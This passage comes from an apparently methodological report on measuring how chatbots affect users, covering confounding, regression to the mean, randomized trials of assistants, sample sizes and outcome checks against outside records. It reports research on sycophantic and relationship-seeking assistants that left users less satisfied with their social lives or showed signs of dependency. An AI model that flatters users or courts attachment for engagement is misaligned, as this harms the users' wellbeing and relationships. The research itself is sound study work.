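Suppose a company has checked its classifier on both lonely users and everyone else, and finds that its chatbot sides with users against their families more often when the users are lonely. The company still can't tell whether the chatbot made any of them lonely. To find out, it needs a comparison group of similar people who used a different assistant, had a different kind of conversation, or had none. Their answers give an estimate of how lonely the users would have been anyway.

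### Why lonely people may use chatbots more

Ruth has to stay home in the evenings because of her father's stroke, so she sees her friends less and uses a chatbot more. Her loneliness and chatbot use rise together, but the stroke caused both. Statisticians call this confounding. Loneliness can also come first and lead to chatbot use.

Repeated surveys help show the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who scored lower on a broad measure of social connection later used chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Increased use did predict increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. The results therefore depend partly on the measure, and Folk and Dunn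 urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Knowing that chatbot use came before an outcome is not enough to show that it caused the outcome. A man whose marriage is failing may turn to a chatbot in March and be much lonelier in June, when his wife moves out. He would have become lonelier even if he had never used the chatbot.

### Why before-and-after scores mislead

A company can't avoid these problems by comparing users only with themselves, before and after they start using its chatbot, because people tend to look for help when they feel worse than usual. Their first score partly reflects a bad patch, which often passes by itself. This is an example of regression to the mean, where a group picked for its extreme scores will, on average, score closer to normal the next time.

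In *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Linden (2013) describes 118 people in the control group of a health coaching study, who received no coaching. Among the 34 with the poorest physical health scores, the average rose from 36.7 to 44.9 on a 100-point scale within three months, while the average for everyone else stayed about the same. If those 34 people had received coaching, the coaches would probably have attributed the improvement to it.

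The size of the effect is possible to estimate. If μ is the population average, x is the group's average at the start, and r is the correlation between first and second scores, the expected change without any help is

(1 − r) × (μ − x)

Slingshot AI built the chatbot Ash for mental health support. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new Ash users for four weeks without a comparison group. All four researchers have worked for Slingshot or received money from it. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and users also reported better sleep, better relationships and more days out of the house. The gains ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations.

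The users started well below the international average for life satisfaction, which is 6.7, and their first and second scores had a correlation of about 0.53. The formula then predicts a rise of

(1 − 0.53) × (6.7 − 4.96) ≈ 0.82

The actual rise was 0.50. The formula assumes that users were ordinary people who were temporarily unhappy, but some were probably unhappy for lasting reasons and would not have returned to 6.7, so the result doesn't mean that Ash made people worse. Even if people like these users normally average only 6.0, regression to the mean could account for almost the whole gain. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean and natural recovery may each explain part of the improvement.

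Control groups in other trials show how much people improve without the treatment being tested. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) combined 107 trials of digital treatments for depression. The 11,803 people in the control groups improved by an average of 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks, more than Ash's users gained on any measure. The comparison is rough because the Ash study did not measure depression and some of the control groups received ordinary medical care.

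An earlier pilot of the same kind of chatbot, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reported much larger gains. Among 299 people, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks and anxiety by 0.79. But the pilot admitted only people with at least moderate symptoms, a kind of selection that produces regression to the mean. In the trials that Tong and colleagues reviewed, control groups improved by 0.55 over 9 to 24 weeks, and people on waiting lists by 0.29. If the pilot's participants were similar, between about a third and three fifths of their improvement in depression might have happened without the chatbot. The rest could be a real benefit, but the pilot had no control group to confirm it.

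The four-week Ash study also counted only people who answered a questionnaire in the app at the end. On average, they had used Ash on nearly 18 of the 28 days, and they used it more than a random sample of its users did. Someone who felt worse and deleted the app in the second week would not be in the results.

Among those who stayed, people who used Ash on more days improved slightly more. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging users to return regularly may therefore help them. But people may return because they are improving, or because they have a settled routine that also helps them sleep. A company that acted on this correlation would be raising engagement without knowing whether that helped users.

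A comparison group doesn't separate the assistant's effect from users' circumstances if people choose which group they are in. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active Ash users with people who registered but stayed inactive. The active users reported better mental and physical health and managed better at work. But they may have been more organised or less ill from the start, and the paper includes a warning against interpreting the differences as effects of Ash.

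### What random assignment adds

If researchers randomly assign people to assistants, lonely people are about equally likely to end up in each group, as are people with sick fathers or failing marriages, even if nobody asked about either. Regression to the mean also affects both groups alike, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's change from the other's.

The result still depends on what the comparison group does. In an experiment described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned students to chat with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, to text an unfamiliar first-year student, or to write a one-sentence diary entry each day. Chatting with Sam didn't change their loneliness. Comparing Sam with the diary tests whether the chatbot does more than a small daily habit, while comparing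 it with the other student tests whether it can replace a person, which is a much harder standard.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which all 981 participants used ChatGPT, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or open-ended conversation, for nine combinations in all. The four outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

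None of the assigned conditions significantly affected these outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Only the comparison between assigned conditions supports a causal claim. If the voice groups had become lonelier than the text group, the voice would have been the likely cause, because participants were assigned to it at random. The researchers did not assign how long people talked. If Ruth had taken part and her father had suffered a second stroke in week two, she might well have used the chatbot more and seen her friends less. Her data would have added to the link between heavy use and loneliness, even though the chatbot caused neither. The difference between the two results is easy to miss because both come from the same randomised trial.

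Heavy use might still be harmful. To test that, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by setting different daily limits.

In an earlier report on the trial, Phang and colleagues wrote that the effects of voice depended on people's initial emotional state and how long they used it. Such patterns can easily arise by chance. The trial measured four outcomes and compared two modes with a third and two topics with a third, which makes 16 tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 56%. Splitting people by mood or time of use raises that chance.

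### Two weeks without AI assistants

Everyone in the MIT trial had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show what happens to people who have none. To test this, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day, between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of popular assistants, and the researchers also checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

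Both groups had to give something up because people who know they are getting the "real" treatment may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. A one-day break reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, since two weeks without AI feels like much more of an intervention.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, with a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.19. In-person contact rose by 0.18 and social support by 0.10. These effects were small, and time spent working, mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

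Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think assistants may replace small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In the fourteen-day group, 7.7% of written responses mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Some of the benefit could therefore come from less screen time, and giving up another app might reduce screen time too.

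People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but those who used it for longer each day did not. This fits poorly with the idea that hours of use make people lonely. The result isn't conclusive, because participants reported their own daily use and people estimate that badly.

Two weeks after the break ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 participants were still answering. Fourteen percent of the fourteen-day group missed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because people could earn $80 for giving up AI for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. When Zhao and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for dropout, the results at the end of the break were similar. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study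 probably left out the people who depend on it most.

The experiment tests the effect of having an assistant at all. It can't show whether a blunter, warmer or less flattering assistant would leave people less lonely, because the break took away every assistant and all the useful things it did. To test that, researchers have to keep the assistant and change only how it behaves.

### Changing only the assistant's manner

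The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran a trial of this kind. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions used humour, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the bond, while the relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal.

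All the versions used the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers, called a steering vector, that goes with relationship-seeking replies. They added it to make the model warmer or subtracted it to make the model colder, at five strengths from −1 to +1. Users can sometimes talk a model out of following written instructions, but they can't easily undo this kind of change that way. In a separate test with 297 people, the replies remained coherent.

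The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions, and 89% finished the study. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the assistant could draw on their earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

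| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations |
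| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The researchers varied only the assistant's manner, so the table shows which survey measures respond to such a change. Answers to questions about the assistant and the user's attachment to it changed clearly, but ratings of helpfulness and scores on the established wellbeing scales did not.

An insensitive scale seems unlikely to explain why emotional health scores didn't change. The margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, and the same scale detected a difference between topics. People who discussed emotional matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Still, four weeks of short conversations might be too little to affect how somebody's life is going, and an average can hide harm to a few people.

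Kirk and colleagues compared how each person's liking for the assistant and sadness at parting from it changed over the month. About 23% grew sadder at parting while liking the assistant less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that the assistant's relationship-seeking behaviour produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it.

The ratings also depended on when people were asked. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others more. A developer who tested the versions for a single day would have greatly overestimated how much users would later like the relationship-seeking ones.

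Engagement and attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the assistant's displays of emotion may have put people off. A developer who compares only two versions can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which two it picks. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sat at 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer would have moved it towards the peak.

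Another trial varied how much the assistant agreed with users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o, and participants didn't know which one they had. In twelve sessions, they discussed situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

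People who used the sycophantic assistant felt better after conversations, and more understood by it, than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations lower). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others and did not differ in mood over the three weeks. Satisfaction with social life was not one of the trial's main outcomes, so another trial should check the result before anyone relies on it. If it holds, asking about one part of life can reveal an effect that a general wellbeing scale misses.

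In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try all three assistants and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. A company that relied on this kind of test would have picked the version that left people less satisfied with their friends and families.

### How many people a trial needs

These effects are small, and a trial needs many people to detect a small effect. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number needed in each is

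n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there is no real difference, the trial has a 5% chance of a false positive. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the real difference is d, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Difference (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
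| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 327 people for each mode, so by this formula it could reliably detect differences of about 0.22 or more. It found no significant effects of voice, which makes large effects unlikely, but it could easily have missed one the size of the effect in the abstention experiment.

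Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of 0.3 and found an effect on loneliness of 0.10. They could detect the smaller effect because they surveyed each person up to five times, which averages out some of the noise. But when a trial has limited power, the effects that reach significance tend to be overestimates, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.10.

Asking people the same questions before the trial reduces the number of people needed. If first and later scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first score multiplies that number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, 1,570 people per group becomes about 800. Dropout increases the number. If only 28.5% answer the later survey, as in Anthropic's study of Claude users, a company that needs 1,570 answers per group has to start with about 5,500 people in each.

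Harm to a minority is harder to detect. If an assistant makes 5% of its users lonelier by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 6,280 people per group. A company could instead recruit only people it thinks are at risk, such as those who already score high on loneliness. These people will probably score lower next time with or without the assistant, but that matters less when both groups start equally lonely.

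### Randomly assigning model versions

Universities have to recruit and pay people for such trials, but a developer already has the users and often has two versions of its model to choose between. A practical trial could go like this:

1. Invite a random sample of users, explain that they may get different versions of the assistant, and survey those who agree.
2. Randomly assign each account to a version and keep it there for, say, three months, without telling the user which version it is.
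3. Send both groups the same questions at the same times, including people who have stopped using the chatbot.
4. Compare everybody according to the version they were assigned, however much they used it.

The company should assign each account, rather than each conversation, to one version of the assistant. If someone uses a flattering version on Monday and a frank one on Tuesday, they can rate each conversation separately, but a later survey of their loneliness can't separate the effects of the two. The versions should also differ as little as possible. If the new one is both less flattering and better at writing code, either change could explain a difference in wellbeing.

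The fourth step includes people who barely used the assistant, because without them the company would again be comparing only people who chose to stay. Suppose lonely users enjoy the flattering version and keep using it, but find the frank version unpleasant and leave. The flattering version's remaining users would then be lonelier than the frank version's, even if neither version had changed how lonely anybody was.

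The same thing happens if lonely users of the frank version stop answering surveys. The company should therefore compare dropout between the groups and, with equal effort in each group, follow up a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

Companies already run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users, so they have most of what these trials require. If OpenAI had also asked both groups in its test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update about regret, loneliness and their relationships a few weeks later, the answers might have given it a reason to hesitate. Waiting for those answers would have delayed the launch, and such delays are probably the main drawback of these trials for a company that releases models every few months. A company can avoid the delay by keeping a small random group on the old version after launch, but it then learns of any harm only after most users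 have the new version.

A trial that compares two versions of an assistant shows only how their effects differ. If both make users lonelier by the same small amount, the groups will look the same and the company may conclude that the assistant does no harm. To detect such an effect, the company could add a third group and pay its members not to use any assistant for a while. At the $80 that Zhao and colleagues offered for two weeks, a group of 1,570 would cost up to about $126,000.

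## Checking what users did and what came of it

A randomised trial can show that an assistant made no difference to people's lives, but not why. The advice may have been wrong, or users may have misread it or agreed with it but not acted on it. An outcome check can show which of these happened.

### From advice to result

Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot whether she can claim a benefit for looking after her father. It tells her to fill in a particular form and attach a letter from his doctor. This helps her only if the advice is correct, she understands it, she sends the form, and the benefit office approves her claim. Even then, the chatbot made no difference to the result if she would have claimed successfully without it.

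| Link | Self-report | Behavioural trace | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice given | What Ruth remembers the chatbot telling her | The reply in the transcript | The benefit office's published rules |
| Advice understood | Her explanation of it in her own words | Her draft of the form | A benefits adviser's marking of the draft |
| Acted on | "I sent it on Monday" | The upload confirmation | The office's receipt |
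| Result | "They approved it" | Payments into her account | The decision letter |
| What would have happened otherwise | Her guess | Whether she had started the form before the conversation | Decisions on claims from a comparison group |

A behavioural trace is evidence left behind by people's actions, such as the time stamp on a saved file. An outside record comes from an organisation with no stake in whether the chatbot looks good or bad.

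Suppose 100 people ask the chatbot about this benefit. It advises 90 of them correctly, 80 understand, 50 send the form and 30 receive the money. If 26 out of 100 similar people without the chatbot also receive the money, the chatbot accounts for only about four of the 30 successful claims that a company could truthfully report. The company can also use these counts to find where to improve the chatbot. Thirty people understood the advice but never sent the form, so a reminder might help more than better advice.

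Collecting outside records is slow and requires the user's permission, so a company will rarely have them for everyone. It can ask all users what they did and check a random sample of the answers against records. If 60% of users say they applied, and the office has forms from 80% of the sampled users who said so, then about 48% of users actually applied, as long as few people forgot that they had.

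### How long to wait

As with a later survey, the right delay for an outcome check depends on the subject.

A programmer learns within minutes whether a program runs, but a bug may take months to surface. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected automatically from the work of 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed code change had all grown several times faster than output. Checks on coding help should probably come when the code goes into use and again about three months later.

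A check on whether a chatbot helped someone study has to take place without the chatbot, and preferably on a later day. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test they took without it straight afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their essays were hardly better than the other group's on the first day, but the ones they wrote a week later, when everyone worked unaided, were clearer and more relevant.

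The time needed before checking outcomes varies most for health advice. Two weeks may be enough to see whether someone with an infection had to go back to the doctor, but the results of advice about exercise or blood pressure take months to see.

Follow-ups on relationship advice need to wait at least a month, and a comparison group matters more the longer the wait, because most people slowly recover anyway. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, distress after a month had fallen by 9.84 points among chatbot users and by 7.26 points in the comparison group, so about three quarters of the chatbot users' improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot conversation. The chatbot's advantage was still detectable but smaller than after a week.

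A check on whether people acted can come sooner, but not on the same day, when good intentions are strongest. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot felt less accountable for them after two weeks than they had at first, and no more accountable than people who had filled in a questionnaire instead.

### The UK advice trial

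The UK AI Security Institute tested whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice and whether doing so benefits them (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

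In eight of the conditions, the chatbot discussed a problem from the participant's chosen area. These conditions covered every combination of three choices:

- whether the chatbot had detailed safety instructions or minimal ones
- whether it had instructions to give specific, practical advice or general advice
- whether it could see the participant's personal details and answers

In the ninth condition, participants talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

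A second model screened every reply for harmful advice, and GPT-4o rewrote any that were flagged. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The results therefore apply to GPT-4o with an extra safeguard that ordinary users did not have.

Two to three weeks later, 2,190 people, or 95%, completed the follow-up. The researchers had raised the pay for this session from at least £12 an hour to £18, which probably helped. In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. About 5% of answers were missing, so the share would have been about 72% if all the missing people had said no, and about 77% if they had all said yes.

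Slightly more people said they had followed the chatbot's advice when it had their personal details (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%). The other two choices had no reliable effect. People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake, and even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

### What the hobby group does to the headline

Three people in four said they had followed a chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the people who had only discussed hobbies. The first figure therefore does not show that the chatbot changed the behaviour of three people in four.

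Some of them probably had followed GPT-4o's suggestions. It made about 0.4 per exchange in those conversations too, and trying a new recipe or a different brand of paint is easy. Others may have already planned to do what it suggested, or said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it. The same explanations apply to an unknown part of the 75.6%.

The groups differ by 16 percentage points. That is a fairer measure than 75.6% of how much more often people reported following advice about a personal problem, but it doesn't measure the advice's effect on what they did. The two groups received different suggestions, and researchers can't tell from the hobby group how many people with a bad back would have booked a doctor's appointment anyway. To find out, they would have to choose a specific action and compare how often similar people took it with and without the advice. If 40% of people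 whom the chatbot advised to see a doctor did so, and 30% of similar people did so without that advice, the advice changed the behavior of about 10% of the people who received it.

All of this also relies on what participants reported. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misremembered what they did or given the answer that sounded best. Of the links in the table above, the trial has a transcript for the first and only self-reports for the next three.

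### Whether the advice made people feel better

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep, work and social life into one wellbeing score. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the differences below are small.

| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice conditions compared with hobby group | −0.09 | −0.02 (not significant) |
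| Advice using personal details compared with hobby group | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Followed advice compared with did not, advice conditions | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Followed advice compared with did not, hobby group | +0.13 | +0.17 |

People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby, possibly because talking about a hobby briefly cheered people up. By the follow-up, the gap had gone and wellbeing in both groups was roughly back where it started. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition had moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar whether or not they had received personal advice.

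In the last two rows, participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice, so the comparisons are not randomised. People who said they had followed it improved more, but the difference was at least as large for advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and start to feel better, or perhaps some people answer every question positively.

Without the hobby group, a company could have reported that three quarters of users followed its chatbot's advice, that those who did said it made them feel better, and that their wellbeing improved more than other people's. All of this would be true without showing that advice on personal problems had helped. But the trial can't show whether a conversation with GPT-4o is better than none, because everyone had one. It also covered only one session, with people who mostly had ordinary problems, so we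 can learn little from it about someone like Ruth, who talks to a chatbot nearly every night.

### Programmers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about results they saw firsthand. In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers to work on real tasks in large open-source software projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The programmers first listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

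For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results come to:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The margin of error on the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes. Even the lower end is well above what the programmers believed after months of doing the work. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had only a description of the study, were further off, forecasting about 61 and 62 minutes.

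The measured times also came from the programmers, who wrote down how long each task took. Most of the work was recorded on screen, so the researchers could check how people spent their time, and they labelled 143 hours of the recordings by hand. The programmers misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they couldn't observe for tasks they had done with it. Random assignment allowed the researchers to estimate this from similar tasks that the same people did without AI.

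The 19% slowdown is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first study were 18% faster with AI, with a margin from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 recruits were 4% faster, with a margin from 15% faster to 9% slower.

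METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose AI cuts the time for submitted tasks by 4%, but programmers hold back one task in five, and AI would cut the time for those by half. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the overall saving would be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 13%. This measurement problem grows as a tool becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

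Asking people is easier, and METR (2026) also surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower figures for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. The answers differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an unnecessary interactive chart. An outcome check on work should therefore measure what the result was worth as well as how quickly it was produced.

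METR doubts the answers too. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Students who didn't notice the loss

The programmers lost time but thought they had saved it. In a school experiment, students learned less than the other students but thought they had learned just as much.

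In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment they ran in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or computers. The researchers assigned each class to practise with only their books, with GPT Base (a chatbot much like ChatGPT), or with GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor used the same model as GPT Base but had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

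| | Practice score | Exam score | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28% | 32% | |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | Learned as much and did as well as the books-only group |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | Did better in the exam than the books-only group |

Students who used GPT Base did 17% worse on the exam than students who never had AI, even though their practice scores suggested that it helped and their opinions suggested that it was harmless. GPT Tutor avoided this loss but didn't improve exam scores, though its users believed it had. When asked how much exam time they would give up to have the AI's help, GPT Base users offered about two minutes more than the books-only group, and GPT Tutor users offered nearly four minutes more.

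GPT Base was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it for the solution. But Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was how students used it. Students most often began by pasting in the question or asking for the answer, so they skipped the work that would have prepared them for the exam, a problem that more accurate models would not solve.

The exam came right after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the loss lasted. It also doesn't show that AI harms learning in general. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI learned more, and those who used it mainly to get explanations kept their gains better than those who had it write for them.

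That trial also shows that people can sometimes judge what AI does for them. Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect on their test scores at close to the measured effect, while those who had gone without it overestimated how much it would have helped.

The programmers' estimate was off by nearly 40 percentage points but the undergraduates' was roughly right, so a company can't correct self-reports by a fixed amount. It has to measure the gap between reported and actual results for its own users and the task in question, at least in a small group, before it can tell how accurate a larger group's answers are.

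### Trials with outside records

Health is one of the few areas where trials have linked chatbot conversations to records that neither the user nor the company wrote. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor, and linked the chatbot's logs to the hospital's records.

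In the logs, the chatbot recommended medical tests without reservations in 94.5% of the cases where it mentioned them, but attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics. The hospital's records show changes in the same direction as this advice. Among patients with access to the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

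Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer made no difference to the others, the whole change must come from those who did, so the effect on them is

4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

for prescriptions and about 16 for tests. Comparing users directly with non-users would have been less reliable, because users were more often young, male and new to the hospital.

The results for health are less clear. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference could be due to chance, and someone who doesn't return may have recovered or gone elsewhere. The records also can't show whether patients needed the prescriptions they didn't get. In the following months, some of the increase in testing remained, but the fall in prescriptions faded.

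Patients' opinions were less favorable than the records. In smaller surveys, patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though Chen and colleagues found no clear change in whether they bought their medicines or completed their tests. A company that relied on satisfaction would have concluded that the chatbot had made the visits worse. The records show no sign of short-term harm, but they aren't enough to determine whether patients were better off.

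Many studies still end before the outcome is known. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) reported on a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Clinicians judged conversations with a specialised assistant to be more thorough and better fitted to the patient than those with an ordinary chatbot, and the assistant's users more often felt prepared for their appointment. But users answered right after the conversation, before they had seen a doctor, so the study has good evidence on the quality of the advice and none on whether the appointments went better.

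Feeling supported is also a poor guide to results in job-seeking. *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Bob Emploi, a French website that gives personalised advice through automated tools. The trial included 212,277 people and randomly encouraged 56.3% of them to use the site, which raised its use by 27 percentage points. According to the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, the researchers combined surveys with the public employment agency's data. Users felt more supported in their search and changed a few of their methods, but they were no more likely to find work over 18 months. Bob Emploi is not a modern chatbot, so the result may not apply to one, but with either tool, a survey about support would not show whether users found work.

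### Following up advice on a job application

A chatbot can easily improve a job application, and the user can see the improvement, but whether it leads to a job is less certain. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that access to an AI writing tool on the job site Freelancer.com made cover letters fit the advertised job better by 0.16 standard deviations, but found only suggestive evidence that it led to more replies from employers. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) describes experiments by economists at Tilburg University in which ChatGPT improved letters without improving applicants' chances. ChatGPT mostly polished the generic parts, while recruiters looked for personal motivation and clear writing.

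A check therefore has to continue at least until the employer replies, and preferably until the person has been in the job for a while. Baier (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, registered a trial in August that plans to measure employment, earnings and how well the job suits the person after six to nine months. A chatbot company could follow a simpler protocol:

1. Invite users who ask for help with a particular application that they haven't sent yet. Ask for separate permission to contact them later and to see their documents.
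2. Randomly give half of them the chatbot's advice on this application and the other half a standard public guide. Offer the second half the chatbot's advice on their next application.
3. Contact everybody on the dates below, including people who never applied.

| When | Questions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | How likely do you think an interview is, from 0% to 100%? What would you change without help? | Current draft |
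| Same day | What was the most important advice, in your own words? | Transcript or guide, and new draft |
| One week | Did you apply? Which suggestions did you use? Did you use any other chatbot or ask anyone for help? | Version sent and confirmation email |
| Six weeks | Did the employer reply? Did you get an interview? | Employer's email, with names removed |
| Six months | Are you in work? Is it this job? What does it pay, and would you take it again? | Payslip or employment record |

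4. Choose one main outcome in advance, such as an interview within six weeks. Calculate it for everyone in each group, whether or not they applied or followed the advice.
5. Check the documents of a random sample and pay people for the trouble of sending them. Don't contact employers, because that could reveal that the applicant had help from AI.
6. Plan for enough people. If 10% of the comparison group get an interview, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,800 people in each group.
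7. Report how many people in each group reached each link, from understanding the advice to starting the job, and how many didn't answer. Give the users' own estimates of their chances next to the interview rate, so that readers can compare them.

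## How the measures can be gamed

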